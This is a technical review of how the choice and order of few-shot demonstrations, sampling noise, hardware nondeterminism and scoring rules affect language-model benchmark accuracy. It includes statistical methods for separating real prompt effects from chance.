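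Weber and colleagues included models fine-tuned to follow instructions in their tests. They found that the number of examples and the balance of labels had small but consistent effects on accuracy, while the wording of the instruction for the test question mattered far more. However, each test question had its own examples, as in the original GPT-3 tests, so these scores don't measure how much accuracy differs between fixed prompts.

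### Models that hardly need examples

Some recent models do as well without demonstrations as with them, at least in mathematics. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested open models of up to 72 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH. They found a fault in common scoring software, which took the last number in the output as the answer even though the prompt told the model to put its answer in a box. Examples had seemed to help mainly because they led models to write answers in a form the software could read. Once the researchers corrected the scoring, most recent models did at least as well with no examples as with eight, whichever of seven methods was used to choose the examples.

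For Qwen2.5 models, replacing half of the text in the examples with "XXX" usually made little difference. Older or weaker models such as Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B still benefited from examples. Cheng and colleagues suggest that training has already taught newer models the patterns of reasoning that the examples show.

Examples help more in classification, but not much for a strong model. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), four examples typically improved GPT-5.2's scores by 1 to 3%, and often improved those of the much smaller Qwen3-8B by over 10%, though one Qwen3-8B score on TREC fell by 4.3%. In *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning in altered versions of the everyday world, examples lowered accuracy for nearly all the models. DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 100% without examples and between 88% and 98% with them, depending on the rules of the altered world.

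If a model makes little use of its examples, replacing or reordering them should have little effect. But a small average gain doesn't establish that the model makes little use of them. If half of the possible sets raised accuracy by three points and the other half lowered it by three, the average gain would be zero, but selectional variance would be substantial. None of these three studies measured the spread over many random sets and orderings.

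There is little direct evidence on leading models. Li and colleagues left out the full-size GPT-5 and Claude models because of cost and time, and stronger models have since overtaken GPT-5.2. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) found that GPT and Claude models changed their answers less often than Llama and Qwen models when the options in multiple-choice questions were reordered. This makes it plausible that they are also less sensitive to the order of demonstrations, but reordering answer options does not measure permutational variance.

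### Classification, written answers and images

Order seems to matter less when the model has to work out and write an answer than when it picks a label. In the data from Li and colleagues, the standard deviation for order averaged 2.3 points on classification and 1.5 on mathematics, while the standard deviation for choice differed less between the two, at 2.5 and 2.2. One likely reason is that a bias towards a label can change many classifications at once, and a mathematics problem has no short list of labels to favour. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the older results of Ajith and colleagues, order had equally small effects on two written-answer tasks and on HellaSwag, which is multiple choice.

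Variance is harder to compare across tasks when they are scored differently. With 64 randomly arranged examples, Baek and colleagues reported a spread of 2.3 points on reasoning, 0.7 on classification and 0.4 on both translation and summarisation. Translation and summarisation scores measure how much the output overlaps with a reference text, so a small change in wording changes the score only slightly. In a reasoning task, a small change in the calculation can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

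The spread can depend on how a program finds the examples, even for the same kind of task. In *Data-Efficient Biomedical In-Context Learning*, the method with the smallest spread on two tasks had a much wider spread than two other methods on a third, identifying interactions between drugs, though its average was better. Switching to a different model for comparing texts narrowed the spread.

*Learning to Select Visual In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) tested the effect of shuffling example images. Gemma 3 4B estimated numbers, such as a person's age, for a test image, given eight example images picked by a trained program. The table compares the mean error with the examples in the program's order, with the same examples shuffled, and with the eight images most similar to the test image.

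| Task | Learned order | Shuffled | Most similar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age in years | 7.05 | 6.51 | 7.61 |
| Aesthetic rating | 0.98 | 1.04 | 0.83 |
| Facial attractiveness | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Quality of ordinary photos | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Quality of distorted images | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

Shuffling helped on two tasks, hurt on two and made no difference on one, which is why order appears not to matter overall. But for age, shuffling changed the error by 0.54 years, almost as much as the program's advantage of 0.56 years over the most similar images. For ordinary photos, it turned the program's small lead into a small deficit. Each test image had only one shuffle and there were no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much of this is due to chance.

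Adding examples had opposite effects on different image tasks. Going from no examples to eight random ones increased the mean error in estimating age from 6.1 to 14.9 years, but reduced the error for aesthetic ratings from 1.32 to 0.92.

### Applying older figures to current models

The largest figures come from small, early models without instruction tuning. These include the 39-point rise in GPT-3's accuracy after a change of order, the 30-point ranges for GPT-2 and Ada's standard deviation of 17.5 points. They are good evidence that such effects can occur, but they don't reliably predict how much a current model's results will vary. The old advice to use four or eight examples, or at least one, is similarly unreliable as a rule for every prompt.

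Most of the standard deviations in the newer results are below 4 points, but Llama-3.1-8B reached 8 on geometry, so it isn't safe to assume that the variation has disappeared. The arithmetic of sampling doesn't depend on the model, so large random sets of examples should still have similar labels. Researchers have to measure how much accuracy depends on the remaining differences for each model and task.

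A small standard deviation can still matter because the benefits of few-shot prompting have shrunk too. On AG News, four examples raised GPT-5.2's score by only 1.4 points when it reasoned before answering. If its score varied by even one point from one set of examples to another, some sets would bring almost no benefit and others nearly twice the average benefit.

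## How much of the measured variance is chance?

Chance can produce a standard deviation of one or two points even when every demonstration set and ordering is equally good. Answers to individual test questions flip between right and wrong, researchers test only a few draws, and many models answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. Crude scoring can add more variation. Chance can't explain the standard deviations of ten points or more in the early GPT experiments, but it could account for much of the variation in newer models.

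### Questions that flip independently

Suppose a researcher tests a model with one demonstration set in many orderings. Let q_i be the share of orderings in which the model answers question i correctly. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the variance of the result on that question is q_i(1 − q_i). This is zero if the model gets the question right in every ordering or wrong in every ordering, and reaches its maximum, 0.25, if the model gets it right in half of the orderings.

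If the questions flip independently of one another, the variance of accuracy over n questions is

[q₁(1 − q₁) + … + q_n(1 − q_n)] ÷ n²

This is item-level noise. With 500 questions and an average q(1 − q) of 0.10, its variance is 500 × 0.10 ÷ 500² = 0.0002. That gives a standard deviation of 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points, even though no ordering is better than any other. The average could be 0.10 if, for example, the model's results never changed on 300 questions and it got each of the other 200 right in half of the orderings.

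The table gives the standard deviation from item-level noise, in percentage points, for tests of different sizes.

| Average q(1 − q) | 100 questions | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.10 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.20 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

Li and colleagues used 500 questions and found an average standard deviation of about two points across example orders. If the average q(1 − q) in their data was near 0.10, independent flips would account for about half of that variance.

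### What makes an ordering better

When questions don't flip independently, the variance of accuracy has a second part:

variance of accuracy = item-level noise + (sum of the covariances between all pairs of different questions) ÷ n²

The covariance between two questions is positive if the orderings that lead to a correct answer on one also tend to lead to a correct answer on the other. A generally better ordering creates positive covariances because it raises the chance of a correct answer on many questions.

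Even tiny covariances can matter here, because 500 questions form 124,750 pairs. An average covariance of only 0.0002 is enough for orderings to differ in real quality by a standard deviation of 1.4 points. With an average q(1 − q) of 0.10, that is a correlation of about 0.002 between two questions, which is too small to detect in a single pair. Over the whole test, it adds as much variance as all the independent flips together.

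Covariances can also be negative. An ordering that makes a model answer Positive more often raises its accuracy on positive reviews and lowers it on negative ones, so many answers can change while overall accuracy stays about the same.

The number of changed answers is therefore a poor measure of how much accuracy varies. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, stray punctuation, paraphrases and similar changes to benchmark questions. They attribute about half of the variance in most open models' results to these changes, and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Their measure is essentially the average q(1 − q) divided by p(1 − p), where p is overall accuracy. At 72% accuracy, an average q(1 − q) of 0.10 would give 0.10 ÷ 0.20, or 50%, even if accuracy on 500 questions had a standard deviation of only 1.4 points. They ran each prompt once, so their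 figure includes any randomness in the model's answers, and they therefore describe it as an upper bound.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* analysed the variance of the average score instead. On MMLU, it attributes only 2.7% of that variance to the prompt, with accuracy between 83.9% and 85.3% across four wordings. Romanou and colleagues' figure for the same benchmark is over 50%. The two studies tested different models and changes, but much of the gap probably arises because Romanou and colleagues counted flips rather than movement of the average.

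### Splitting the test in half

A researcher can check for real differences between orderings as follows:

1. Test many orderings and record which questions the model gets right in each.
2. Split the test questions at random into two halves.
3. Compute each ordering's accuracy on both halves.
4. Correlate the two accuracies across the orderings.

If some orderings are truly better, those that do well on one half should also do well on the other. The correlation between the two halves should be near zero if the differences come only from independent flips.

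Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, used this test on image classifiers that had the same design and training data and differed only in their random seed. Jordan trained 60,000 networks for each of several training lengths and split the 10,000 test images in half. After short training, networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. After full training, the correlation nearly vanished, and the top quarter of networks on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points.

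Results on individual images showed the same independence. Of the fully trained networks, 36.2% recognised one image and 60.7% recognised another. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. The formula for independent flips predicted a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.145 points, and Jordan measured 0.149.

Suppose that on a few-shot test of 500 questions, real differences between orderings and item-level noise each contribute a standard deviation of 1.4 points. If we split the test into two halves of 250 questions, the noise variance in each half is twice as large, so the expected correlation between the halves is 1 ÷ (1 + 2) = 0.33. The formula 2r ÷ (1 + r) converts a correlation r into the real share of the variance on the full test, which here is one half.

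The test needs many orderings. With ten, an estimated correlation is typically off by about 0.33, so a true value of 0.33 is hard to distinguish from zero. Splitting the questions differently doesn't solve this, because the ten orderings stay the same. Li and colleagues used ten sets in ten orderings each. With that design, a researcher could average the ten correlations and reduce the error to about 0.1. The same test works for demonstration sets if each draw is a different set.

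Another approach is to subtract the item-level noise from the observed variance. Jordan proves that the result, multiplied by n ÷ (n − 1), is an unbiased estimate of the variance in true accuracy, meaning accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar questions. With only m orderings, the average of q(1 − q) is slightly too low, and multiplying it by m ÷ (m − 1) corrects this.

Jordan also applied the subtraction to two language models, each fine-tuned 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases. BERT-base's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but only 0.21 remained after subtracting the noise. For BERT-large, 2.08 of 2.24 points remained. Picking the best of many runs would therefore be nearly useless for the smaller model but worthwhile for the larger one. A search for the best ordering has the same problem, since a top score that comes from independent flips won't recur on new questions.

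### How precise is a standard deviation from 16 draws?

Ajith and colleagues computed each sensitivity from 16 draws. A standard deviation is itself an estimate, and another 16 draws would give a different one. If accuracies follow a bell curve and s is the standard deviation of m draws, a 95% interval for the true value runs from

s × √((m − 1) ÷ b) to s × √((m − 1) ÷ a)

where a and b are the points that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. For 16 draws, a is 6.26 and b is 27.49, so the interval runs from 0.74 to 1.55 times s.

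| Draws | 95% interval, as a multiple of s | If s is 7 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 | 4.2 to 20.1 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 | 4.8 to 12.8 |
| 16 | 0.74 to 1.55 | 5.2 to 10.8 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.34 | 5.6 to 9.4 |
| 100 | 0.88 to 1.16 | 6.1 to 8.1 |

On a single model, 16 draws are too few to rank most methods by sensitivity. If the draws for two methods are independent, one method's standard deviation has to be about 1.7 times the other's for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

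The interval also depends on the scores following a bell curve, and a bell curve poorly describes the scores of a prompt that usually works but occasionally collapses. If one draw in 16 collapses on average, the chance that a sample of 16 contains no collapse is (15 ÷ 16)¹⁶, or 36%. Without a collapse in the sample, the measured standard deviation would be small and the experimenter would miss the problem.

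Averaging over models makes the estimate more precise. With 16 draws, the standard error of a standard deviation is about 18% of its value. Averaging over 13 models with similar spreads and independent errors divides this by √13, to about 5%, or 0.35 points if the average standard deviation is 7 points. The error is larger if a few models contribute most of the spread. It could be smaller because Ajith and colleagues also averaged over five instructions per method, but that helps much less if all five were tested with the same demonstrations.

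This precision is enough to compare tasks. The difference between about 2 points on NQ-Open and 8 on CosmosQA is far too large to be chance. The one clear difference between methods, in permutational sensitivity on Emotion, is probably not chance either.

Most of the other differences between methods are much smaller. Ajith and colleagues count the tasks on which each method had the lowest sensitivity, and the null instruction has the most wins for selectional sensitivity, with three. All nine winning margins are below 0.1 points, so these wins are no reason to choose one method over another. On BoolQ, the winner had 4.62 points and the runner-up 4.63, and on TriviaQA three methods have the same published value of 2.59.

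On some tasks, the methods' averages are even closer together than we would expect from independent draws. The seven averages on CosmosQA lie within 0.17 points of each other, whereas independent draws for seven equally sensitive methods should give a spread of at least 0.5 points. The methods were therefore probably tested with the same demonstration sets, in which case an unusual sample would raise or lower all seven averages together. Sharing sets would make comparisons between methods more precise, but not the estimate of the overall level for the task.

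### Different answers to the same prompt

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the term prediction noise for the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt. Data noise is the variation that comes from testing on one sample of questions instead of another equally good one. By the law of total variance, the two add up:

total variance = variance of q_i between questions + average of q_i(1 − q_i)

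Here q_i is the chance that the model answers question i correctly when it gets the same prompt again. The first term is the data variance and the second is the prediction variance. Dividing either by the number of questions gives its contribution to the variance of a score. Averaging many answers per question reduces the prediction contribution towards zero, but reducing the data contribution takes more questions.

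Wang uses HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, to show the effect on comparisons between two models. At 50% accuracy, the standard error of one model's score is √(0.25 ÷ 164), or about 4 points. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is √2 times as large, and the difference must be at least 1.96 times its standard error to be significant at the 5% level. The last column of the table gives this smallest detectable difference.

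| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, with averaging | 4 | 8 |
| Paired | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, with averaging | 1–2 | 2–4 |

A paired test compares the two models on each question, so a question that is hard for both does not add noise. Random variation in each model's single answer remains. Averaging over repeated answers removes that variation but not the differences in difficulty between questions. Using both methods leaves little except the real differences between the models, so the smallest detectable difference falls from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

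To measure prediction noise, a researcher can run the same prompt K times and compute the variance of the K scores. A much better estimate computes the variance of the K results on each question, averages these variances over the questions and divides by the number of questions. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, Wang found that the variance of the first estimate was about 500 times that of the second. The second estimate assumes that the randomness affects each question separately. This is true when the model picks its words independently for each question, but not when the researcher changes the order of the examples between runs, because all questions in a run share the same order.

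Repeated runs show how much of the apparent effect of order is prediction noise. Suppose a researcher runs each ordering five times, and the scores within an ordering have a standard deviation of 1.5 points (invented figures). The averages for the orderings have a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Averaging five runs leaves some noise, so the variance due to order is 1.6² − 1.5² ÷ 5 = 2.1, a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. With one run per ordering, the researcher would have measured a standard deviation of √(2.1 + 1.5²), or 2.1 points, and attributed all of it to order. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns of this mistake and attributes 10 to 34% of the variance in models' outputs to repeated sampling.

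In *Beyond the Singular*, Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) ran four models 50 times each on the same benchmark prompts, without demonstrations. The table shows the prediction noise on GSM8K's mathematics problems as the gap between each model's best and worst runs. The expected gap is calculated from the paper's mean accuracies and standard errors, assuming that questions vary independently.

| Model | Expected gap | Measured gap |
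|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.2 points | 2.3 points |
| Ministral 8B | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.1 | 18.6 |

Independent flips explain the gaps for Qwen and Ministral almost exactly, but they can't explain the 18.6-point gap for the smaller Llama model. In at least one run, something such as a software fault or a problem with extracting the answers must have affected many questions at once. A single such run could make one ordering look very bad.

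### Variation at temperature zero

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. Researchers often set it to zero to try to remove prediction noise. At zero, the model always picks the most likely next word (greedy decoding), but in practice the same prompt can still produce different answers.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in different orders can give different results. The differences are tiny, but they can decide which of two nearly tied words ranks first. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) shows a case in which "know" led "have" by 49.8% to 43.9% on one system, while "have" led by 0.01 points on another. Everything the model wrote after that word could then differ.

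Yuan and colleagues tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size (how many requests the system handles together). On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation of accuracy in BF16 was 0.8 to 1.6 points, close to what Li and colleagues found when they reordered demonstrations in mathematics. On AIME'24, a competition with 30 problems, it reached 9.2 points for one reasoning model. With so few problems, a change in whether one answer is correct moves accuracy by 3.3 points, and if a coin toss decided whether each answer was correct, the standard deviation would be 9.1 points. Computing in the more precise 32-bit format reduced the variation to almost nothing on both tests.

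People who use a model through a company's servers usually can't control these conditions. Willison, a software developer, quotes an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab that results vary mainly because the batch size changes with the number of requests on a server. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the company's fix makes results independent of batch size but slows one of the main calculations by about 20%, and results can still differ between types of processor.

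The problem should be smaller when a model only has to choose a label. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the computed probability of a word varied noticeably between systems when it was between 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all when it was near 0 or 1. A one-word answer is therefore likely to change only on questions where the model is nearly undecided. A long solution contains hundreds of words, and a near tie at any of them can change the rest of the solution.

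Item-level noise between orderings would remain even if each ordering always gave the same answers, because a new ordering slightly changes all the probabilities and can flip the answers to borderline questions. Wang found something similar on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code. Lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 mostly turned prediction noise into data noise. Prediction noise was the larger of the two at 0.8 and the smaller at 0.2, but the total was about the same.

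### Variation from the scoring rule

A faulty scoring rule makes the same mistake every time, so its errors are systematic. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) notes that fixing the prompt or the answer parser corrects such errors but not the variance between repeated runs. However, when prompts lead a model to phrase its answers differently, the rule may fail more often with some prompts than with others, which looks like sensitivity to the prompt.

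Hua and colleagues tested Gemma-2 with 12 prompt templates on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. When they took the answer option with the highest probability as the model's answer, accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote its answer and a second language model compared it with the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for these scores, which must be an error, because 12 scores with that standard deviation can't span more than about 2.5 points.) For the much older Llama-2-7B, the standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8, so the improvement did not depend on using recent models.

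Some of the remaining half point for Gemma-2 is item-level noise. Human checkers marked the model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates, and 86% of the questions got the same mark every time. The agreement statistics and the model's 90% accuracy imply an average q(1 − q) of about 0.02, where q is the probability that the model answers a given question correctly. If the researchers used all 1,172 questions in the standard test set, independent flips between right and wrong answers would alone produce a standard deviation of about 0.4 points.

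The judge can add variation too. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy had a standard deviation across templates of 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini was the judge and 2.0 points when Gemini judged its own answers.

This result on wording applies only partly to demonstrations. Some of the templates asked for "Option A" and others for a number or a full sentence, so a rigid scoring rule was bound to suit some better than others. Demonstrations drawn from one pool in one format all show the same form of answer, which removes most of that mismatch. A better judge also would not have helped the failing prompts of 2021, because a model that answers Negative to nearly every review gets most of the positive ones wrong, no matter how its answers are read.

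Hua and colleagues changed the demonstrations in only one test, on MATH, where each template came with different solved examples. Accuracy varied little, and the rankings of the models under different prompts had an average correlation of 0.96. The rule-based scoring recognised equivalent formulas and gave much the same results as the judge. These results suggest that wording and examples both had small effects on these models in mathematics, but the test can't separate the two. Even so, the answers to 32% of the 50 questions that people checked changed between right and wrong at least once over the 12 prompts.

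Scoring is a more serious concern when the model writes a long answer and some demonstrations teach the expected format better than others. If only some sets or orderings lead the model to write answers that the software can read, selectional and permutational variance will include this difference in format. The scoring fault that Cheng and colleagues found in mathematics tests could have this effect. Researchers can check without running the model again, by scoring the saved answers with a second rule and computing both standard deviations.

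## Does a small variance mean that a result is robust?

A small variance shows only that accuracy stayed about the same across the prompts a researcher tried, which does not by itself make a result robust. A useless model can have a variance of zero, and a model can keep the same accuracy while many of its individual answers change. Methods designed to lower the variance have effects on accuracy that range from large gains to large losses.

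### Steady but useless

A model that answers Positive to every film review scores 50% on a test with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, regardless of which examples the prompt contains or their order. Its selectional and permutational variances are both zero.

Variance can be small even when accuracy is close to chance. Chang and Jia (2022), in *Data Curation Alone Can Stabilize In-context Learning*, tested GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on Scicite, a task of sorting citations in scientific papers into three equally common classes. Contextual calibration, which corrects for biased answers, lowered the standard deviation of accuracy across 50 random prompts from 7.2 percentage points to 2.6. It also lowered mean accuracy from 43.8% to 35.4%, where guessing would score 33.3%.

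Accuracy also has less room to vary near 0% and 100%. Suppose one ordering doubles the odds of a right answer compared with another. If the worse ordering scores 50% (odds of 1 to 1), the better one scores 67%, but if the worse one scores 95% (19 to 1), the better one scores only 97.4%. By the same arithmetic, variation that gives a standard deviation of 4 points around a mean of 70% gives only about 0.9 points around a mean of 95%. A method that raises accuracy from 70% to 95% will therefore usually lower the variance too, so the lower variance is little extra evidence in its favour.

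### Equal scores with different answers

Two orderings can both score 80% and still disagree on 40% of the questions, if the questions they get wrong do not overlap. With five such orderings, each wrong on a different fifth of the test, the model answers no question correctly under all five.

Per-question consistency measures this directly. It is the share of orderings that produce a question's most common answer, averaged over all questions. *Towards Order Fairness* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the Consistency Rate. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Cheng, Zhang and Qiu, 2026) also uses a stricter measure, the share of questions that a model gets right in every ordering. The table compares both measures with the standard deviation for four invented models, each tested in five orderings on a task with two possible answers.

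| Model | Accuracy in each ordering (%) | Standard deviation | Right in every ordering | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| B | 80, 80, 80, 80, 80 | 0 | 80% | 100% |
| C | 80, 80, 80, 80, 80 | 0 | 0% | 80% |
| D | 84, 82, 80, 78, 76 | 3.2 | 76% | 97.6% |

Model A always answers Positive. Model B makes the same mistakes in every ordering, while model C gets a different fifth of the test wrong each time. With each worse ordering, model D gets the same questions wrong plus a few more. It has the largest standard deviation of the four but changes far fewer answers than model C.

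Adding questions to a test can shrink the permutational variance without making the model's answers more consistent. If q_i is again the share of orderings in which the model gets question i right, two random orderings disagree about that question with probability 2q_i(1 − q_i). When q_i(1 − q_i) averages 0.10, they disagree on an average of 20% of the questions, however long the test is. The permutational variance can still fall because a longer test reduces the item-level noise in accuracy.

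This may not matter to someone who only needs the overall error rate, but it matters a lot to a person whose insurance claim the model is classifying.

Cheng, Zhang and Qiu reordered the answer options, rather than the demonstrations, in 191 questions about images. LLaVA-1.5-7B was right 40.3% of the time on average, but it got only 7.3% of the questions right in every order. The researchers then removed the option letters and scored the content of each option instead. The share of questions right in every order rose to 28.3%, and the share with the same answer in every order rose from 17.3% to 61.3%. With this method, the model therefore gave the same wrong answer every time on a third of the questions, so high consistency, like low variance, is not a sign of accuracy.

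### Changing answers in stronger models

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested whether much stronger models keep giving the same answers when their accuracy stays steady. They put about 10,000 tokens of nonsense words in front of benchmark questions. This text contained no demonstrations, so the experiment does not measure selectional or permutational variance.

For each question, the researchers collected 20 answers without the added text and 20 with it, two for each of ten texts. They subtracted the share of right answers without the text from the share with it. Instability is the average size of these changes, whether gains or losses. Worst-tail degradation is the average loss among the worst-affected tenth of the questions.

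Both measures would be above zero by chance alone, because 20 answers give only a rough estimate for each question and the second measure picks out the worst results. To estimate how much of each measure was due to chance, the researchers computed the same measures with both groups of answers drawn from the runs without added text, then subtracted the results. The table gives the corrected figures, in percentage points, for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

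| Model | Accuracy without the text | Change in accuracy | Instability | Loss in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1's overall accuracy did not change, because gains on some questions made up for losses on others. On the worst-affected tenth of the questions, its chance of a right answer fell by about 20 points. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to reason step by step, that drop shrank to 6.4 points. The affected questions differed from model to model, with an average correlation of 0.00 between two models' changes, so a list of fragile questions for one model would not help with another.

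These figures probably understate how often answers change from one added text to the next. The change for each question is an average over ten texts, so a text that helps can cancel out one that hurts.

In one variant of the experiment, which was closer to few-shot prompting, the prompt contained 20 earlier questions from the same benchmark with the model's own answers, instead of made-up words. On both benchmarks where the researchers tried this with GPT-5.4, it caused more instability than made-up words, random tokens or web pages did. Demonstrations could well have a similar effect, though the study compared prompts with and without added text, not different sets of demonstrations.

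Low instability can also result from low accuracy. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions, GPT-4.1 had an instability of only 1.0 point, but it got just 3.8% of the answers right to begin with, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

### Consistently wrong answers

Chu and colleagues tested models on eight random orders of the examples or documents that accompany each question. They sorted the questions into those a model always gets right, those it always gets wrong and those it gets right only in some orders. The last group was large for Llama-3.2-3B. After ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K mathematics problems, this model was 22.9% accurate and 56.8% consistent, meaning that its most common answer appeared in only four or five of the eight orders on average. On SST-2 film reviews, it was 89.5% accurate and 99.1% consistent.

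Fine-tuning a model to give the same answer whatever the order of the examples can make it more consistent but less accurate. Chu and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on five datasets, showing each training question with its examples in eight different orders. Consistency was higher than with ordinary fine-tuning in 12 of the 15 cases, but accuracy was lower in 14. On CM17K, a set of mathematics word problems, Qwen-2.5-3B's consistency rose from 78.0% to 83.2% while its accuracy fell from 28.3% to 18.8%. The model had become more likely to repeat the same wrong answer when the order changed.

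Some of the lost accuracy may come from overtraining rather than from reordering itself, because eight copies of each question meant eight times as many training steps on the same 2,000 questions.

Chu and colleagues' method uses reinforcement learning. It rewards correct answers and gives an additional reward when the model does well across all eight orders of a question. A consistently wrong answer gets no reward. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy rose in all 15 cases and consistency in 14, although most of the gains were small. For Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, accuracy rose by 0.3 points and consistency by 1.7. Consistency and accuracy can therefore improve together, at least when the training rewards both.

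### Are sensitive answers more often wrong?

Concern about steady but biased models goes back to Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relation between Sensitivity and Accuracy in In-Context Learning*. They defined the sensitivity of an answer as the share of altered prompts that lead the model to a different answer. They altered the prompts by reordering the examples, using instructions written by other people, or changing the instruction automatically. They tested GPT-J and the smaller GPT-Neo on ten classification datasets.

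The researchers found that label bias hides sensitivity to the prompt. A model with a strong preference for one label keeps choosing it when the prompt changes, so it looks stable. After they corrected the bias, sensitivity was about twice as high on average and up to 2.8 times as high. Removing a bias may therefore make more answers change with the prompt, even though the model has improved.

They also found that sensitive answers are more often wrong. For changes in example order, the correlation between sensitivity and accuracy across questions averaged −0.40 for GPT-J and −0.35 for GPT-Neo. A system can therefore decline to answer when reordering the examples changes its answer. This worked better than declining when the model's highest probability was low.

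It might seem to follow that a prompting method with a lower variance is likely to be more accurate. But much of the correlation comes from simple arithmetic that applies to any method. Suppose a task has two possible answers and the model gets question i right with a share q_i of the prompts. When a prompt leads to the right answer, a share 1 − q_i of the prompts would change it. When a prompt leads to the wrong answer, a share q_i would. Let a be the mean accuracy and v the average of q_i(1 − q_i). Averaging over all the right answers, and then over all the wrong ones, gives

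average sensitivity of right answers = v ÷ a

average sensitivity of wrong answers = v ÷ (1 − a)

With an accuracy of 80% and v = 0.08, the sensitivity is 10% for right answers and 40% for wrong ones. Wrong answers are more sensitive whenever accuracy is above 50% and any answers change, and having more than two possible answers cannot make the gap smaller. This relation holds whether a method's answers change constantly or hardly ever, so it can't show which kind of method is more accurate.

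The correlation is across questions under one method, whereas ranking methods requires comparing them on the same questions. Chen, Zhao and colleagues describe their result as correlational, not causal. There are also direct counterexamples. On the Emotion task, for instance, Ajith and colleagues found that the three kinds of instructions with the lowest permutational sensitivity were the least accurate.

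### Models that ignore order

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) proves that when examples are independent draws, so that their order carries no information, averaging a model's predictions over all orderings never increases its risk (expected loss). This is a theoretical reason to want a model that ignores the order of its examples.

Averaging a model's predictions over several orderings never gives a larger squared error than the orderings have on average. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 in one ordering and 0.5 in another. The squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13, while the average prediction of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09. Averaging can still lower accuracy, however. If three orderings give the right one of two answers probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.10, the model is right in two of the three, but the average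 is 0.37, so the combined answer is wrong. Averaging over every ordering also takes many runs, since five examples have 120 orderings.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting the Potential of Seq2Seq Models as Robust Few-Shot Learners*, proposed two cheaper methods for T5, a Google model with one part that reads the input (the encoder) and another that writes the answer (the decoder). Both methods pair each example separately with the test question, so the encoder never processes the examples as a sequence. In late fusion, the model computes the probability of each possible next word from every pair, then adds the results:

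score(word) = P(word | example 1, question) + … + P(word | example k, question)

A sum is the same in any order, so permutational variance is zero by construction. Early fusion instead joins the encoder's outputs before passing them to the decoder. Order can still affect the probabilities slightly, but it never changed a score in the experiments.

Lee and colleagues put five examples in all 120 orderings on four tasks, with 50 test questions from each. The table gives the averages.

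| Model and method | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B, ordinary prompt | 52.2% | 2.0 points |
| T5, ordinary prompt | 60.6% | 4.5 points |
| T5, early fusion | 68.0% | 0.0 points |
| T5, late fusion | 67.5% | 0.0 points |

Fusion raised the mean and removed the variance, so the worst ordering became as good as the average one. But a ranking by standard deviation would put OPT-13B ahead of T5 with an ordinary prompt, even though OPT-13B was 8 points less accurate. The gains from fusion may also have little to do with order. T5 was trained on short inputs, and fusion keeps each input short by processing the examples separately.

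Some of the zeros probably arose because the model had not learned one of the four tasks, WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The two answers are equally common, and in Lee and colleagues' main results, T5 with either kind of fusion scored between 50.0% and 50.2%. Such scores suggest that the model was giving almost the same answer to every question.

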